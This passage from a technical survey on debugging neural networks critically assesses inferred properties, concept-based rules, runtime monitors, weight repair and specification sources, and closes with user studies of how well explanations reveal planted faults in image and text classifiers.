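| The model relies on a spurious feature | Changing that feature alone changes the prediction | Edit the training data, as SPIRE does |
| The training data has too few examples of some situation | The model is often wrong when a named concept, such as a shadow, is present | Collect more examples |
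| The model fails on a group of inputs that nobody has identified | An activation pattern goes with wrong outputs | Inspect the inputs that share the pattern |
| Some weights are defective | Right outputs for a class share a pattern that failing inputs lack | Change the weights that feed the differing neurons |
| Inputs in use differ from the training data | Neuron values stay within the range seen in training | Raise an alarm when they leave it |
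| The model gives a dangerous output in a known situation | The output stays within a safety bound in that situation | Examine any counterexample |

### Rules for right and wrong outputs

Prophecy can extract rules for the inputs that a network gets wrong, which seems close to what someone debugging it wants. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman found such a rule, with thresholds on only five neurons, for a network that classifies handwritten digits. On held-out images it had a precision of 80 per cent and a recall of 30 per cent, so for every 40 misclassified images it flags 12, along with 3 correctly classified ones. Networks for this task usually misclassify only a few per cent of digits, so a precision of 80 per cent is far above the base rate of errors. But the rule does not explain what went wrong in the images it flags.

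The same approach worked much less well on CLIP, the model that matches images with captions. Its task was to tell cars from trucks, and it was right on 98.12 per cent of 5,173 images. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman used 400 images that it got right and 97 that it got wrong. Their percentages imply that the held-out part contained 149 images, 100 right and 49 wrong. The rule for wrong outputs had a recall of 8.16 per cent and a precision of 36.36 per cent, which correspond to

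$$\frac{4}{49} = 8.16\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{4}{11} = 36.36\%$$

The rule therefore flagged 11 images, of which 4 were errors and 7 were false alarms. For the rule that was supposed to identify right outputs, the recall was 69 per cent and the precision 66.99 per cent:

$$\frac{69}{100} = 69\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{69}{103} = 66.99\%$$

The base rate of right outputs was 100 in 149, or 67.11 per cent, so this precision is no better than chance. The last column of the table gives the number of wrong outputs one would expect among the same number of images picked at random:

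| Rule | Images covered | Right outputs | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For wrong outputs | 11 | 7 | 4 | 3.6 |
| For right outputs | 103 | 69 | 34 | 33.9 |

The warnings would be even less reliable in ordinary use, where errors are rarer. At the same rates, the first rule would flag about 8 of the 97 errors in the full set of 5,173 images, along with about 355 correct outputs.

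Both rules were perfect on the training images, but there were only 348 of them. With 263,168 activations per image to choose from, a decision tree can easily find a few that separate the images by coincidence, which probably explains the drop.

An appendix describes an attempt to improve the rules by treating cars and trucks separately. The new rules identified 1 of 21 misclassified cars and 3 of 28 misclassified trucks, again 4 of 49 errors. They flagged 12 images, one more than before. The held-out results do not support the claim by Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman that the main rules "show potential in capturing the logic" behind the model's behaviour.

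### Properties stated in human concepts

Even when a rule about neurons is accurate, someone still has to work out what the inputs it covers have in common. *Feature-guided analysis*, a 2023 extension of Prophecy, starts from the concepts instead. For example, people mark which images contain a shadow, and the method fits a decision tree that predicts this label from neuron values. The postcondition is now the presence of a shadow, so the rule detects shadows from the network's neuron values. To learn anything about errors, one then has to compare the network's accuracy on images with and without the concept.

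The method's developers tried it on TaxiNet. With help from domain experts they chose ten features, and they labelled 450 images by hand. The labelling was already useful, because it showed that every image had been taken by day, under cloud and in good visibility. They extracted rules from half of the images and tested them on the rest. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, a replication study, reprint the results, which include these:

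| Concept | Neuron conditions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre line present | 4 | 93.0% | 100% |
| Centre line absent | 2 | 100% | 12.0% |
| Shadow present | 3 | 100% | 69.2% |
| Dark skid marks | 2 | 94.4% | 43.5% |
| Aircraft on the line | 6 | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| No skid marks | 2 | 0% | 0% |

The good rules are short and suggest what to do next. TaxiNet was inaccurate and often exceeded the experts' limits on images with shadows or dark skid marks. Developers could add more such images to the training data, using the rules to find them among unlabelled images. TaxiNet also struggled when the centre line was missing, as expected for a network trained to follow that line. Rejecting those images before they reach the network is a better response than training on more of them. The method's developers did not report retraining TaxiNet, so it isn't known whether adding images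 with shadows would have fixed the errors.

They also combined concepts into rules about when the output is correct. One rule is that the output is correct if the centre line is present, there is no shadow and the aircraft is on the line. A rule like this is easy to read and directly concerns errors, but they reported no precision or recall for it.

For an object detector trained on street scenes, the average precision was 74 per cent and the average recall 32 per cent. In their replication, Formica and colleagues found much higher precision, 99.6 per cent for handwritten digits and 99.4 per cent for images of three types of lymphoma. But their tests were easier in some respects. Most of the "concepts" were the classes themselves, such as the digit 1, or groups of classes, such as the digits with a circle in them. Before extracting the rules, they also removed images that the network had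 misclassified. The lymphoma images had true labels only for whole slides, not for the small patches used in the tests. They kept the patches that an existing network classified with a score above 95 per cent and apparently used its answers as labels. The high precision therefore shows that a rule can predict a network's confident output, which is less useful for debugging than finding a shadow.

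Average recall in the replication was 60 per cent for digits and 46 per cent for lymphomas, and it depended heavily on the network. With a different network for digits it rose to 82 per cent. Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*, raise recall by joining several rules for the same concept with "or". Rules from different branches of one decision tree never cover the same input, so their recalls simply add up. In an example from the paper, 4,000 images have the concept. One rule covers 2,900 of them and 31 others, and a second covers the remaining 1,100 and 221 others. Joined together, they have a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of

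$$\frac{2{,}900 + 1{,}100}{2{,}900 + 1{,}100 + 31 + 221} = 94.1\%$$

In the experiments, joining the ten rules with the highest recall raised average recall on test images by 25.8 percentage points for digits and 30.8 for lymphomas, while precision fell by less than one point. The joined rule is harder to read, though. Single rules for digits had 23 conditions on average, so ten joined together could have more than 200.

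### Proving a bound under a concept

A concept can also be the precondition of a safety bound. An engineer might require that a car never steers far to the left when the road bends to the right. No one can write "the road bends to the right" as a condition on pixels, so a verifier has nothing to work with. In 2020, Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, proposed training a second, small network to detect the condition from neurons near the output of the first. Let $n$ be the values of those neurons, $h(n)$ the detector's answer and $g(n)$ the output that the rest of the driving network computes from $n$. The verifier then has to prove that

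$$\text{for every } n \in S:\quad h(n) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; g(n) \text{ is not far left}$$

The proof involves only the last few layers, so it doesn't need to cover the millions of neurons before them. The set $S$ contains the neuron values to consider. If it contained every value that any image could produce, it would include values produced by pure noise, so Cheng and colleagues use the range of values seen in the training data. The proof holds only within this range, so a monitor has to raise a warning whenever the car meets an image that produces values outside it.

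They applied this to a network from Audi that computes where a car should go next. They proved that it never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, but could not prove that it never suggests going straight. They suspect that the network is the reason. This makes the failed proof the more interesting result for debugging, although confirming the fault would require a real image as a counterexample.

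The detector failed for some conditions. One trained to recognise vehicles in the next lane did little better than random guessing. The proposed explanation is that the network's last layers discard information that the output doesn't need. The failure could be a useful clue in debugging if the output should depend on those vehicles.

A detector that makes mistakes also weakens the proof. If $\gamma$ is the probability that an image has the condition and the detector misses it, Cheng and colleagues obtain a guarantee with probability $1 - \gamma$. This probability can be falsely reassuring. Suppose that 5 per cent of images show a right-hand bend and the detector misses 40 per cent of those. Then $\gamma$ is 0.02 and the guarantee holds with probability 98 per cent, but the proof leaves out 40 per cent of the images with right-hand bends.

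### Monitoring a network in use

Rules that predict whether an output is right or wrong can also be used while a network runs, to warn of likely errors. Prophecy extracts such rules at several layers and checks each new input against them. It issues a warning if the rules at more layers predict a wrong output than a right one.

Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, compared this with two other monitors. SelfChecker estimates which class each layer's values most resemble, and warns if most of the layers disagree with the final prediction. DeepInfer works backwards from a condition on the output to conditions on the input features, and counts how many of these a new input violates. The comparison uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect warnings and 0 for warnings at random:

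$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here $TP$ and $FN$ are the wrong outputs with and without a warning, and $FP$ and $TN$ are the right outputs with and without one. These are the results for a network that classifies the small photographs of CIFAR-10:

| Monitor | Warnings on wrong outputs | Warnings on right outputs | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophecy | 91 of 1,860 | 186 of 8,140 | 0.06 |
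| Prophecy, balanced data | 1,511 of 2,043 | 1,423 of 7,957 | 0.50 |
| SelfChecker | 1,251 of 1,955 | 239 of 8,045 | 0.68 |
| DeepInfer, adapted for images | 3,938 of 4,401 | 1,492 of 5,599 | 0.63 |

Prophecy was almost useless at first, probably because the network was right on most of its training data and the decision trees had few errors to learn from. With equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, it caught about three-quarters of the errors, but nearly half of its warnings were false. That rate of false warnings may be acceptable if a person can check each warning, but not if every warning stops a car.

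The ranking of the three monitors is less certain than the scores suggest. All three were tested on the same network, which made 1,955 errors on 10,000 test images, but DeepInfer's figures include 4,401 wrong outputs. The same problem affects the results for 29 small networks with tabular data, where the average scores were 0.41 for DeepInfer, 0.33 for SelfChecker and 0.31 for Prophecy. One of these networks made 202 errors in predictions about bank customers, but the figures imply 648 errors for DeepInfer, 538 for SelfChecker and 232 for Prophecy. Because the error counts differ, the scores can't establish which monitor is best. Pinconschi and colleagues themselves report great difficulty in reproducing earlier results and in running the tools on new data.

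### From one error to many

A developer with a single misclassified input may want more examples before attempting a fix. Gopinath and colleagues took an image of the digit 1 that a network had classified as 2. They extracted the activation pattern behind this prediction and computed a box from it, as they had for the aircraft network. Any image drawn from the box should also get the label 2, so the developer can generate as many similar errors as needed.

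They suggest inspecting these images for the cause and adding them to the training data, but give no results from doing so. The box guarantees only that the network outputs 2. An image in it may no longer look like a 1, so a person has to check the labels. Training on these images also might fix only the small region they all come from.

### Repairing the weights

*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) uses inferred patterns to change the network. It finds a pattern that many correctly classified inputs of a class share at some layer. If a neuron's state on a misclassified input of that class doesn't match the pattern, *NNrepair* changes the weights that feed this neuron until the input fits the pattern.

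In their worked example, a small network should give class 0 to the input $(1.5, 2)$ but gives class 1. Correct inputs of class 0 have a certain neuron off, and here it is on. Two earlier neurons feed it, with values of 2.5 and 2.75 and weights of 2 and $-1.5$:

$$2 \times 2.5 - 1.5 \times 2.75 = 0.875$$

To choose a weight to change, Usman and colleagues compare how much each connection contributes on failing and on passing inputs. The second connection shows the larger increase, 2.81 against 2.0. They then ask a solver for a change $\delta$ that switches the neuron off:

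$$2 \times 2.5 + (-1.5 + \delta) \times 2.75 \le 0$$

Any $\delta$ below about $-0.32$ works, and the solver returns $-0.4$. The two classes had been tied at 12.69, and the tie counted as class 1. After the repair, class 0 scores 14 and class 1 scores 10.5. Further constraints keep the correctly classified inputs in their pattern. For a real network, the method computes a separate repair for each class and then combines them.

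Usman and colleagues also tried a simpler repair that changes only the last layer. It uses the true labels directly and needs no patterns. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on ordinary images, on images with a planted white square that triggers a wrong answer (poisoned), and on images altered slightly to fool the network (adversarial):

| Test images | Repair guided by patterns | Last-layer repair |
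|---|---|---|
| Digits, weaker network | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| Digits, stronger network | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Digits, poisoned | +1.81 | +45.56 |
| Digits, adversarial | +3.87 | +10.40 |
| Photographs | +0.03 | +0.16 |
| Photographs, poisoned | +0.81 | +3.77 |
| Photographs, adversarial | +0.34 | +0.27 |

Both gains highlighted in the paper's abstract, 45.56 and 10.40 points, came from the repair that uses no patterns. The largest gain with patterns was 3.87 points, and that repair lowered accuracy on ordinary digits by 4.15 points. So the paper gives little evidence that inferred properties make repair more effective.

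One reason may be that an on/off pattern often doesn't separate right from wrong outputs. In a second example from the paper, the network misclassifies the input $(0.6, 1)$ although every neuron is in the same on/off state as for $(0, 1)$, which it classifies correctly. The failing input already fits the pattern, so a repair guided by the pattern would change nothing.

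## Deciding whether a property reveals a fault

Repairing a network requires knowing which of its outputs are wrong. An inferred property doesn't identify them, because it only describes what the network does. Proving the property makes that description certain but doesn't show that the network should behave that way.

The toy network predicts class 1 for every input with $x_1 - x_2 > 0$ and $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$. Suppose its developers wanted class 1 exactly when $x_1 > x_2$. Then class 1 is correct for every input the property covers, so the property reveals no fault. The network's errors lie outside the property's region, for instance at $(4, 3)$, where it predicts class 2 instead of class 1.

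Now suppose they wanted class 1 exactly when $x_1 > 0$, the sign rule. At $(-1, -3)$ the first layer gives $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 0$, and the outputs are 1 and $-1$. The network therefore predicts class 1 although $x_1$ is negative, and the proved property guarantees this error. The table compares the two rules on a square centred on the origin, counting ties as class 2:

| | Comparison rule | Sign rule |
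|---|---|---|
| Class 2 at $(4, 3)$ | Wrong | Wrong |
| Class 1 at $(-1, -3)$ | Right | Wrong |
| Inputs covered by the property | All right | Half wrong |
| All inputs in the square | 93% right | 68% right |

The network, the property and the proof are the same in both columns, so no further analysis of the network could show which column applies.

### Why specifications are scarce

Developers rarely have a rule as clear as either of these. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that it is extremely hard to define when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need a neural network. Geng and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because people use machine learning when they can't write the definition, but then need the definition to verify the result. Mangal, Nori and Orso say in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks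 via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* that the only specification available is usually the set of example inputs and outputs.

People can often write a partial specification, which restricts the outputs without determining them. The most common one is local robustness, which requires that small changes to an input don't change its class. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) explains that this requirement still makes sense for images and text, where a full specification is often impractical or impossible. Mangal and colleagues would also state such requirements as probabilities, because a network that lacks robustness only at very unlikely inputs may be good enough. On that view, a single counterexample doesn't show that the network is faulty.

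Some tasks do have an exact rule. *Spec2Weights* (2026) studies networks that a language model writes directly from a specification, so wrong outputs are easy to identify. In a maze that was a single long corridor, errors began exactly where a running total became too large for a 16-bit number format to store, at 684 steps in one format and 88 in another. But an ordinary program can also solve a maze, which lends some support to Bollig's point.

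### A 1 or a 7

Geng and colleagues' 2022 work on activation patterns illustrates the difference between describing a network's behavior and judging whether it is wrong. They show a handwritten test digit that follows the pattern for 1 but has the label 7, and take it as a sign that "even data itself can be imperfect". In an appendix, they show similar images for every digit and argue that a person would be more likely to blame the labels than the network.

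Even if the pattern guarantees the label 1, the proof can't show whether someone mislabelled a 1, the network misread a 7, or the handwriting is ambiguous. Geng and colleagues blamed the label because of how the image looks to a person, not because of the pattern.

The guarantee is also doubtful. Geng and colleagues call the pattern verified, but they proved the pattern for 1 only with $\delta = 0.99$, and by their count no test image with another label follows that version. Eight such images follow the wider pattern with $\delta = 1$, for which the verifier could rule out only two of the nine wrong labels, even among images close to one particular 1. The disputed image therefore probably follows only the wider pattern, which has not been shown to guarantee the label 1.

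The researchers also suggest that all images of a digit follow the same pattern, apart from noisy examples. But if an image counts as noisy because it doesn't fit a pattern, the remaining images will fit by definition. A fairer test would mix the disputed images with ordinary ones and show them to people who see neither the label nor the prediction. The appendix contains only examples that the researchers found interesting, so it can't show how often the label was wrong.

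### Proofs that depend on the background

A network can also meet a requirement for reasons that look wrong. Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2024), in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, examined which parts of an image proofs of local robustness depend on.

Their method, ProFIt, looks at the last hidden layer. For each neuron $i$, the verifier computes a range $[l_i, u_i]$ that contains its value for every permitted version of the image. If $c_i$ is the neuron's weight in the margin between the right class and a rival, its importance is

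$$|c_i| \times \max(|l_i|, |u_i|)$$

If each input to the toy network varies by up to 0.5 around $(2, -3)$, $g_1$ lies between 2 and 3, and $g_2$ stays at 0. The margin is $2g_1 - 2g_2$, so the importance of $g_1$ is 6 and that of $g_2$ is 0, and $g_1$ alone is enough for the proof. ProFIt looks for a sufficient subset of neurons by removing the less important half of the candidates and checking whether the verifier can still prove the property. On an ordinary network for handwritten digits with 100 neurons in this layer, two neurons were enough on average.

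Banerjee and colleagues then used gradients to see which pixels affect the most important neuron's range. In ordinary networks, these pixels included parts of the background. In networks trained to be provably robust, they excluded most of the background but also some of the object. Combining provable robustness training with adversarial training seemed to give the best balance.

They call background pixels spurious by a standard of their own. The network's outputs meet the requirement, and what a proof depends on cannot violate a requirement about outputs alone, because, as they note, another network with identical outputs could have a different proof. The standard is also questionable for digits, since a stroke across the empty area at the top can turn a 1 into a 7. Their comparison rests on looking at gradient maps, but the maps suggest an experiment. One could change the background by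 more than the proof allows, leave the object alone, and see whether the label changes when it shouldn't.

### Standards from outside the network

Each of the standards available from outside the network has its own blind spots:

| Standard | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Wrong outputs on labelled inputs | Wrong labels, and spurious features that the test data shares |
| Expert judgement | Behaviour that contradicts knowledge of the field | Mistakes that experts share, and cases they didn't think of |
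| Reference algorithms | Outputs that no trusted method would give | Errors that the trusted methods share |
| Relations between inputs | Inconsistent outputs | Consistent errors |
| A ban on using a feature | Direct dependence on that feature | Use of a correlated substitute |
| An intact model | Changes caused by later damage | Faults that the intact model already had |

The usual first check is against labels, but the X-ray model matched its held-out labels while relying on ink. Experts can supply requirements that the labels miss, though these may conflict with the data. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) tested models of lateral spreading, the sideways movement of ground in an earthquake, against four specifications. Models trained without constraints violated all four. When the prediction could only rise or only fall as each feature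 increased, one type of model satisfied three, but its accuracy fell from 80.1 to 67.2 per cent. It still violated the fourth, which set a threshold on the output that a constraint on direction can't guarantee. A verifier can't tell whether the lost accuracy came from accidental patterns in the data or the specifications are too simple for real ground.

Reference algorithms are available when a network replaces an older method that people trust. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses two such algorithms to judge Pensieve, a network that picks one of six bit rates for the next few seconds of a streamed video. The paper's tool, SpecTRA, divides the input space into cells. It keeps each cell that has enough decisions from both algorithms and at least one rate that neither algorithm chose there. It then groups nearby cells and draws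 a box around each group. The box is the precondition, and the postcondition allows any rate that either algorithm chose in those cells.

One of the 30 resulting specifications applies when 4 to 5 seconds of video are buffered and the last three downloads, from latest to earliest, took 2.8–6.6, 2.8–6.6 and 5.4–9.2 seconds. It allows only the two lowest bitrates, 300 and 750 kilobits per second, because a higher one could make the video pause.

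A verifier found violations of 28 of the 30 specifications in the largest version of Pensieve. In a separate search for violations, Chaudhary and colleagues found an input where only one 4-second chunk was in reserve after a slow download. The network chose the highest rate, 4,300, while one of the older algorithms would have chosen 300.

The figure of 28 sounds worse than it is, because one bad input anywhere in a box counts as a violation, even if that input never occurs in practice. On recorded test data, the same network followed the specifications on 98 per cent of the inputs they covered. One of the two reference algorithms followed them on only 87 per cent, although the specifications came partly from its own decisions. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the specifications covered 21 per cent of the network's inputs and 59 per cent of the algorithm's. Still, a violation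 alone doesn't establish a fault. Chaudhary and colleagues intend the specifications as guidance, since developers adopt a network to outperform the older algorithms, and some departures from the specifications may be improvements.

Hand-written rules from earlier work covered much less, only 1 and 7 per cent of the two algorithms' test decisions.

Checking a relation between inputs can reveal a fault even when nobody knows the right answers. Under the comparison rule, swapping two unequal inputs should swap the class. The toy network predicts class 2 at both $(4, 3)$ and $(3, 4)$, so it must be wrong at one of them, although the relation doesn't show which. Doubling both inputs should preserve the class under either rule, but checking this reveals no faults in this network, because the class is always preserved, even where it is wrong. The right relation to check also depends on what the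 network is supposed to do. Under the sign rule, both $(4, 3)$ and $(3, 4)$ should get class 1, so it would be a mistake to require the class to swap.

A ban on using a feature applies however accurate the model is. Bollig gives the example of a network that must ignore sensitive features when it assigns credit or jobs. If changing only an applicant's sex changes the decision, the network violates the ban. But a network can pass this test and still infer the sensitive feature from other features, as the translation model may have inferred a doctor's gender from the profession.

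Comparison with an intact model works best for damage that happened at a known time, such as a programming error that reset some weights. Suppose an earlier version of the toy network gave $h_2$ zero weight in the second layer. That version predicts class 1 exactly when $x_1 > x_2$, so the two versions disagree at $(4, 3)$, and the changed weights are the obvious place to look for the cause. Under the sign rule, however, the earlier version was also faulty.

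Proving that two versions agree is awkward because, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes, the common format for stating properties handles only one network at a time. One workaround is to join the two versions into a single network with a shared input, as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* did for a circuit and its full model.

### Whether a mined pattern can be a specification

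Some researchers would rather learn specifications than write them. Gopinath and colleagues proposed in 2019 that properties based on activation patterns "can act as formal specifications", and Geng and colleagues argue that specifications need their own learning algorithm. *AutoSpec* (2024) presents a system that generates specifications from data, on the grounds that writing them by hand is laborious and prone to error. Geng and colleagues' strongest claim is that any data covered by a verified pattern "provably belongs to the corresponding class". If so, a pattern that covered the whole class would be a machine-checkable definition of it.

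The objection is that this is circular, because the verifier proves only that the network assigns the class, not that the class is correct. Under the sign rule, the toy network's pattern would put $(-1, -3)$ in the wrong class despite the proof.

Research on ordinary software gives some reason to take the objection seriously. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested three language models on programs with errors, and only about a quarter of each model's specifications were correct. GPT-5.5 wrote many more specifications that the checking software accepted, but its share of correct ones was only slightly higher.

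In *SWE-Proof* (2026), models wrote both a fix for a software problem and a specification for it. Auditors who never saw the fix rejected 92.3 per cent of the specifications when the fix had failed and 50.5 per cent when it had worked. Part of this gap may be because hard problems make both the fix and the specification harder to get right. Either way, a specification is a weak check on a product when both come from the same source.

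*Seeking Specifications* (Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson, 2025) distinguishes between specifying what a program does and specifying what its author intended, and studies whether users can direct a language model towards one or the other. Verified patterns specify what a network does, so they are useful for checking whether a later version still behaves the same way.

Still, the reasoning is only partly circular. Geng and colleagues chose the images for each pattern using the training labels, which bring in human judgement. They also counted how many test images with other labels follow each pattern, a test that a pattern can fail. These counts support the claim that nearly all test images that follow the pattern for 1 are 1s, while the proof is about how the network labels such images, which is always as 1. The phrase "provably belongs" merges the two claims, presenting statistical evidence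 about handwriting as if it were proof.

### Using surprise as a guide

A middle position is to use inferred properties to choose what to examine, and have people decide whether a property reveals a fault. People who know the task would look most closely at the properties that surprise them. Gopinath and colleagues' aircraft rules had some of this effect, since experts confirmed that the rules were valid and new.

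In the toy network, every input with $-1 \le x_1 \le 2$ and $-5 \le x_2 \le -2$ gets class 1. This fits the comparison rule, but someone who has the sign rule in mind will object that $x_1$ can be negative. They may never have written that rule down, but seeing the property helps them state it as a specification, which they can then test the network against on other inputs.

This works only for properties that people can read, which rules out long lists of neuron states. A surprise can also be a false alarm, as seems to have happened with the model that predicted patients' sex from retinal scans. An unsurprising property can leave a fault undetected. For example, someone with the comparison rule in mind would accept the toy network's proved property without learning of the error at $(4, 3)$.

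The evidence for this approach consists of examples. Gopinath and colleagues do not report how many aircraft rules the experts saw or whether they rejected any, so we cannot tell how often surprising rules turned out to be faults. Comparing that rate with the results of spending the same time on misclassified inputs would be useful.

Until someone measures this, it is best to treat a surprising property as a reason to look for a specific violation. That means stating the rule the network seems to break, finding a realistic input on which the network breaks it, and asking someone to judge that input without seeing the network's output. The Pensieve example with one chunk of video left meets most of these conditions. The rule is to avoid pauses, and an older algorithm independently chose the lowest rate. The example still lacks evidence that real viewers' devices get into that state.

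## How well people and AI agents find bugs

To measure how well a method finds faults, researchers need models with known faults. They usually plant a fault, for example by pasting a mark onto every training image of one class, and then check whether a person, a tool or an AI agent finds it. These studies don't need a separate specification because the experimenters decide what counts as a fault.

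The studies set three tasks. Detecting a fault means deciding whether a model has one. Locating it means identifying the feature, training data or weights responsible. Repairing it means changing the model to remove the fault.

### What a planted fault needs

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) discusses how to plant a fault in a model that classifies text. One earlier method added the word "text" at a random place in every positive film review and "video" in every negative one. This made the reviews ungrammatical, so anyone who reads a few can spot the trick without an explanation. Idahl and colleagues instead removed all the negative reviews that contained "movie". The remaining reviews read normally, but "movie" appears only in positive ones.

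The experimenters must also check that the model has learned the planted pattern. Here, the model's accuracy on test reviews containing "movie" dropped to 47.5 per cent, about the same as guessing, which showed that it had. When the test data contains the planted pattern, learning it can instead raise the model's score. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to recordings of happy speech and measured how well the model recognised happiness, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.761 to 0.943, so a developer who saw only the scores would have preferred the faulty model.

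Another problem is choosing which examples to show people. Fewer than 3.3 per cent of the reviews contained "movie", so someone who read the explanations of 20 random reviews would have at least an even chance of seeing no review with that word. In many studies, participants see only examples with the fault, which makes explanations look more useful than they would be in practice.

### Birds, dogs and 54 testers

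In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues planted bugs in the training data, the model and the test inputs. Their main network distinguished birds from dogs with 94 per cent accuracy. To plant a spurious feature, they put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting network distinguished sky from bamboo with 97 per cent accuracy in images without animals, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds.

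They then compared heatmaps from 15 attribution methods using a measure of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. When they compared each heatmap with one based on the background alone, each method's average similarity was between 0.78 and 0.98. When they used a simpler reference, an image with all its weight on the background, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and the other two scored below 0.08. Most of the methods therefore highlighted the background.

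Mislabelled training examples were harder to recognise. The researchers flipped 10 per cent of the labels and compared heatmaps of the same image from two networks, one trained with the correct label and the other with the wrong one. The similarity between the two heatmaps ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so they gave little sign of which label was wrong. When the researchers reset a network's upper layers to random weights, some heatmap methods, including Guided Backpropagation, produced almost the same heatmap as before.

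Two heatmaps can look alike even when their pixel scores differ greatly. For pictures of clothing, Integrated Gradients heatmaps from a network trained on clothing and one trained on handwritten digits had a similarity of 0.69, but the rank correlation between their pixel scores was about zero. Both heatmaps probably traced the outline of the garment, which is what a person would notice.

In the user study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells models for recognising dog breeds. They saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. These are the median ratings:

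| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted bug | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Mislabelled training data | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With Integrated Gradients, the median rating was the same for the sound model and the one that relied on backgrounds. Participants clearly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but said they did so mainly because its predictions were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues note that people may rely less on predictions when they know less about the subject than they do about dogs.

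### When nobody knows what to look for

The researchers who examined the bird and dog heatmaps knew that the background mattered. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help when the user doesn't know what the spurious feature is. They used photographs of dogs and X-rays of hands and knees, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

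The researchers checked whether each model relied on the signal by adding it to images the model had put in other classes. A model counted as spurious if this moved more than 85 per cent of the images to the class whose training images had the signal, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10 per cent.

To look for false alarms, they gave tagged images to normal models too. The table shows how closely the heatmaps from Integrated Gradients resembled one with all its weight on the tag:

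| Task | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breed | 0.79 | 0.77 |

For dogs, models that used the tag were hard to distinguish from models that ignored it. With plain gradients, the model that ignored the tag scored higher (0.76) than the one that used it (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model uses it, which is consistent with the impossibility theorems for attribution.

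Adebayo and colleagues also compared heatmaps from spurious and normal models on images without the tag, since a user who doesn't know about the tag might see only those. They conclude that the methods do not reveal the fault in this case. The heatmaps did differ, though: for three of the four methods the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by their own rule of thumb. This difference may come only from training the two networks separately, and a user would not know how to interpret it.

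They then asked 200 people to rate models, after warning one group about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user names, or the training examples that had most influenced a prediction. A control group saw only predictions. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
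|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model. TCAV can measure the model's reliance on a tag only if someone thinks to test for tags, so it helped people confirm a suspicion they already had.

### Information that people don't see

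Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human user with a trained classifier and reached a more favourable conclusion. For each of three planted signals (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 networks that relied on the signal and 100 that did not. The classifier learned from explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then sorted explanations of the other 30 of each kind by whether the network relied on the signal. The score is the classifier's accuracy, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

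The classifier scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on simple black-and-white shapes with heatmaps from Integrated Gradients, and between 0.99 and 1.00 on coloured three-dimensional shapes. It was almost as accurate on images that had no planted signal and belonged to a class that had never carried one in training, even though nothing in those heatmaps would have alerted a person.

The two studies are compatible, because explanations can contain information about a fault that people can't recognise. But the classifier was trained on explanations of 70 networks with that fault, even though Cardozo and colleagues describe the signal as unknown. Someone with one suspect model has no such collection. The classifier may also have picked up other effects of training on altered images, so its success doesn't show that the heatmaps identified the signal.

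Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, used the same idea to decide which explanations are worth testing on people. In their SimEvals, they train a program on the information that participants would receive and measure how well it answers the participants' questions. They compared such programs with people on three tasks. The first was to predict a model's output, and the second was to say whether raising one feature would raise the output. The third was to say whether a model's training data had a particular bug, in which the ages of 10 per cent of the high earners had been replaced with the average age, 38.

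| Task | Explanation | Trained program | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Effect of raising a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect the data bug | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

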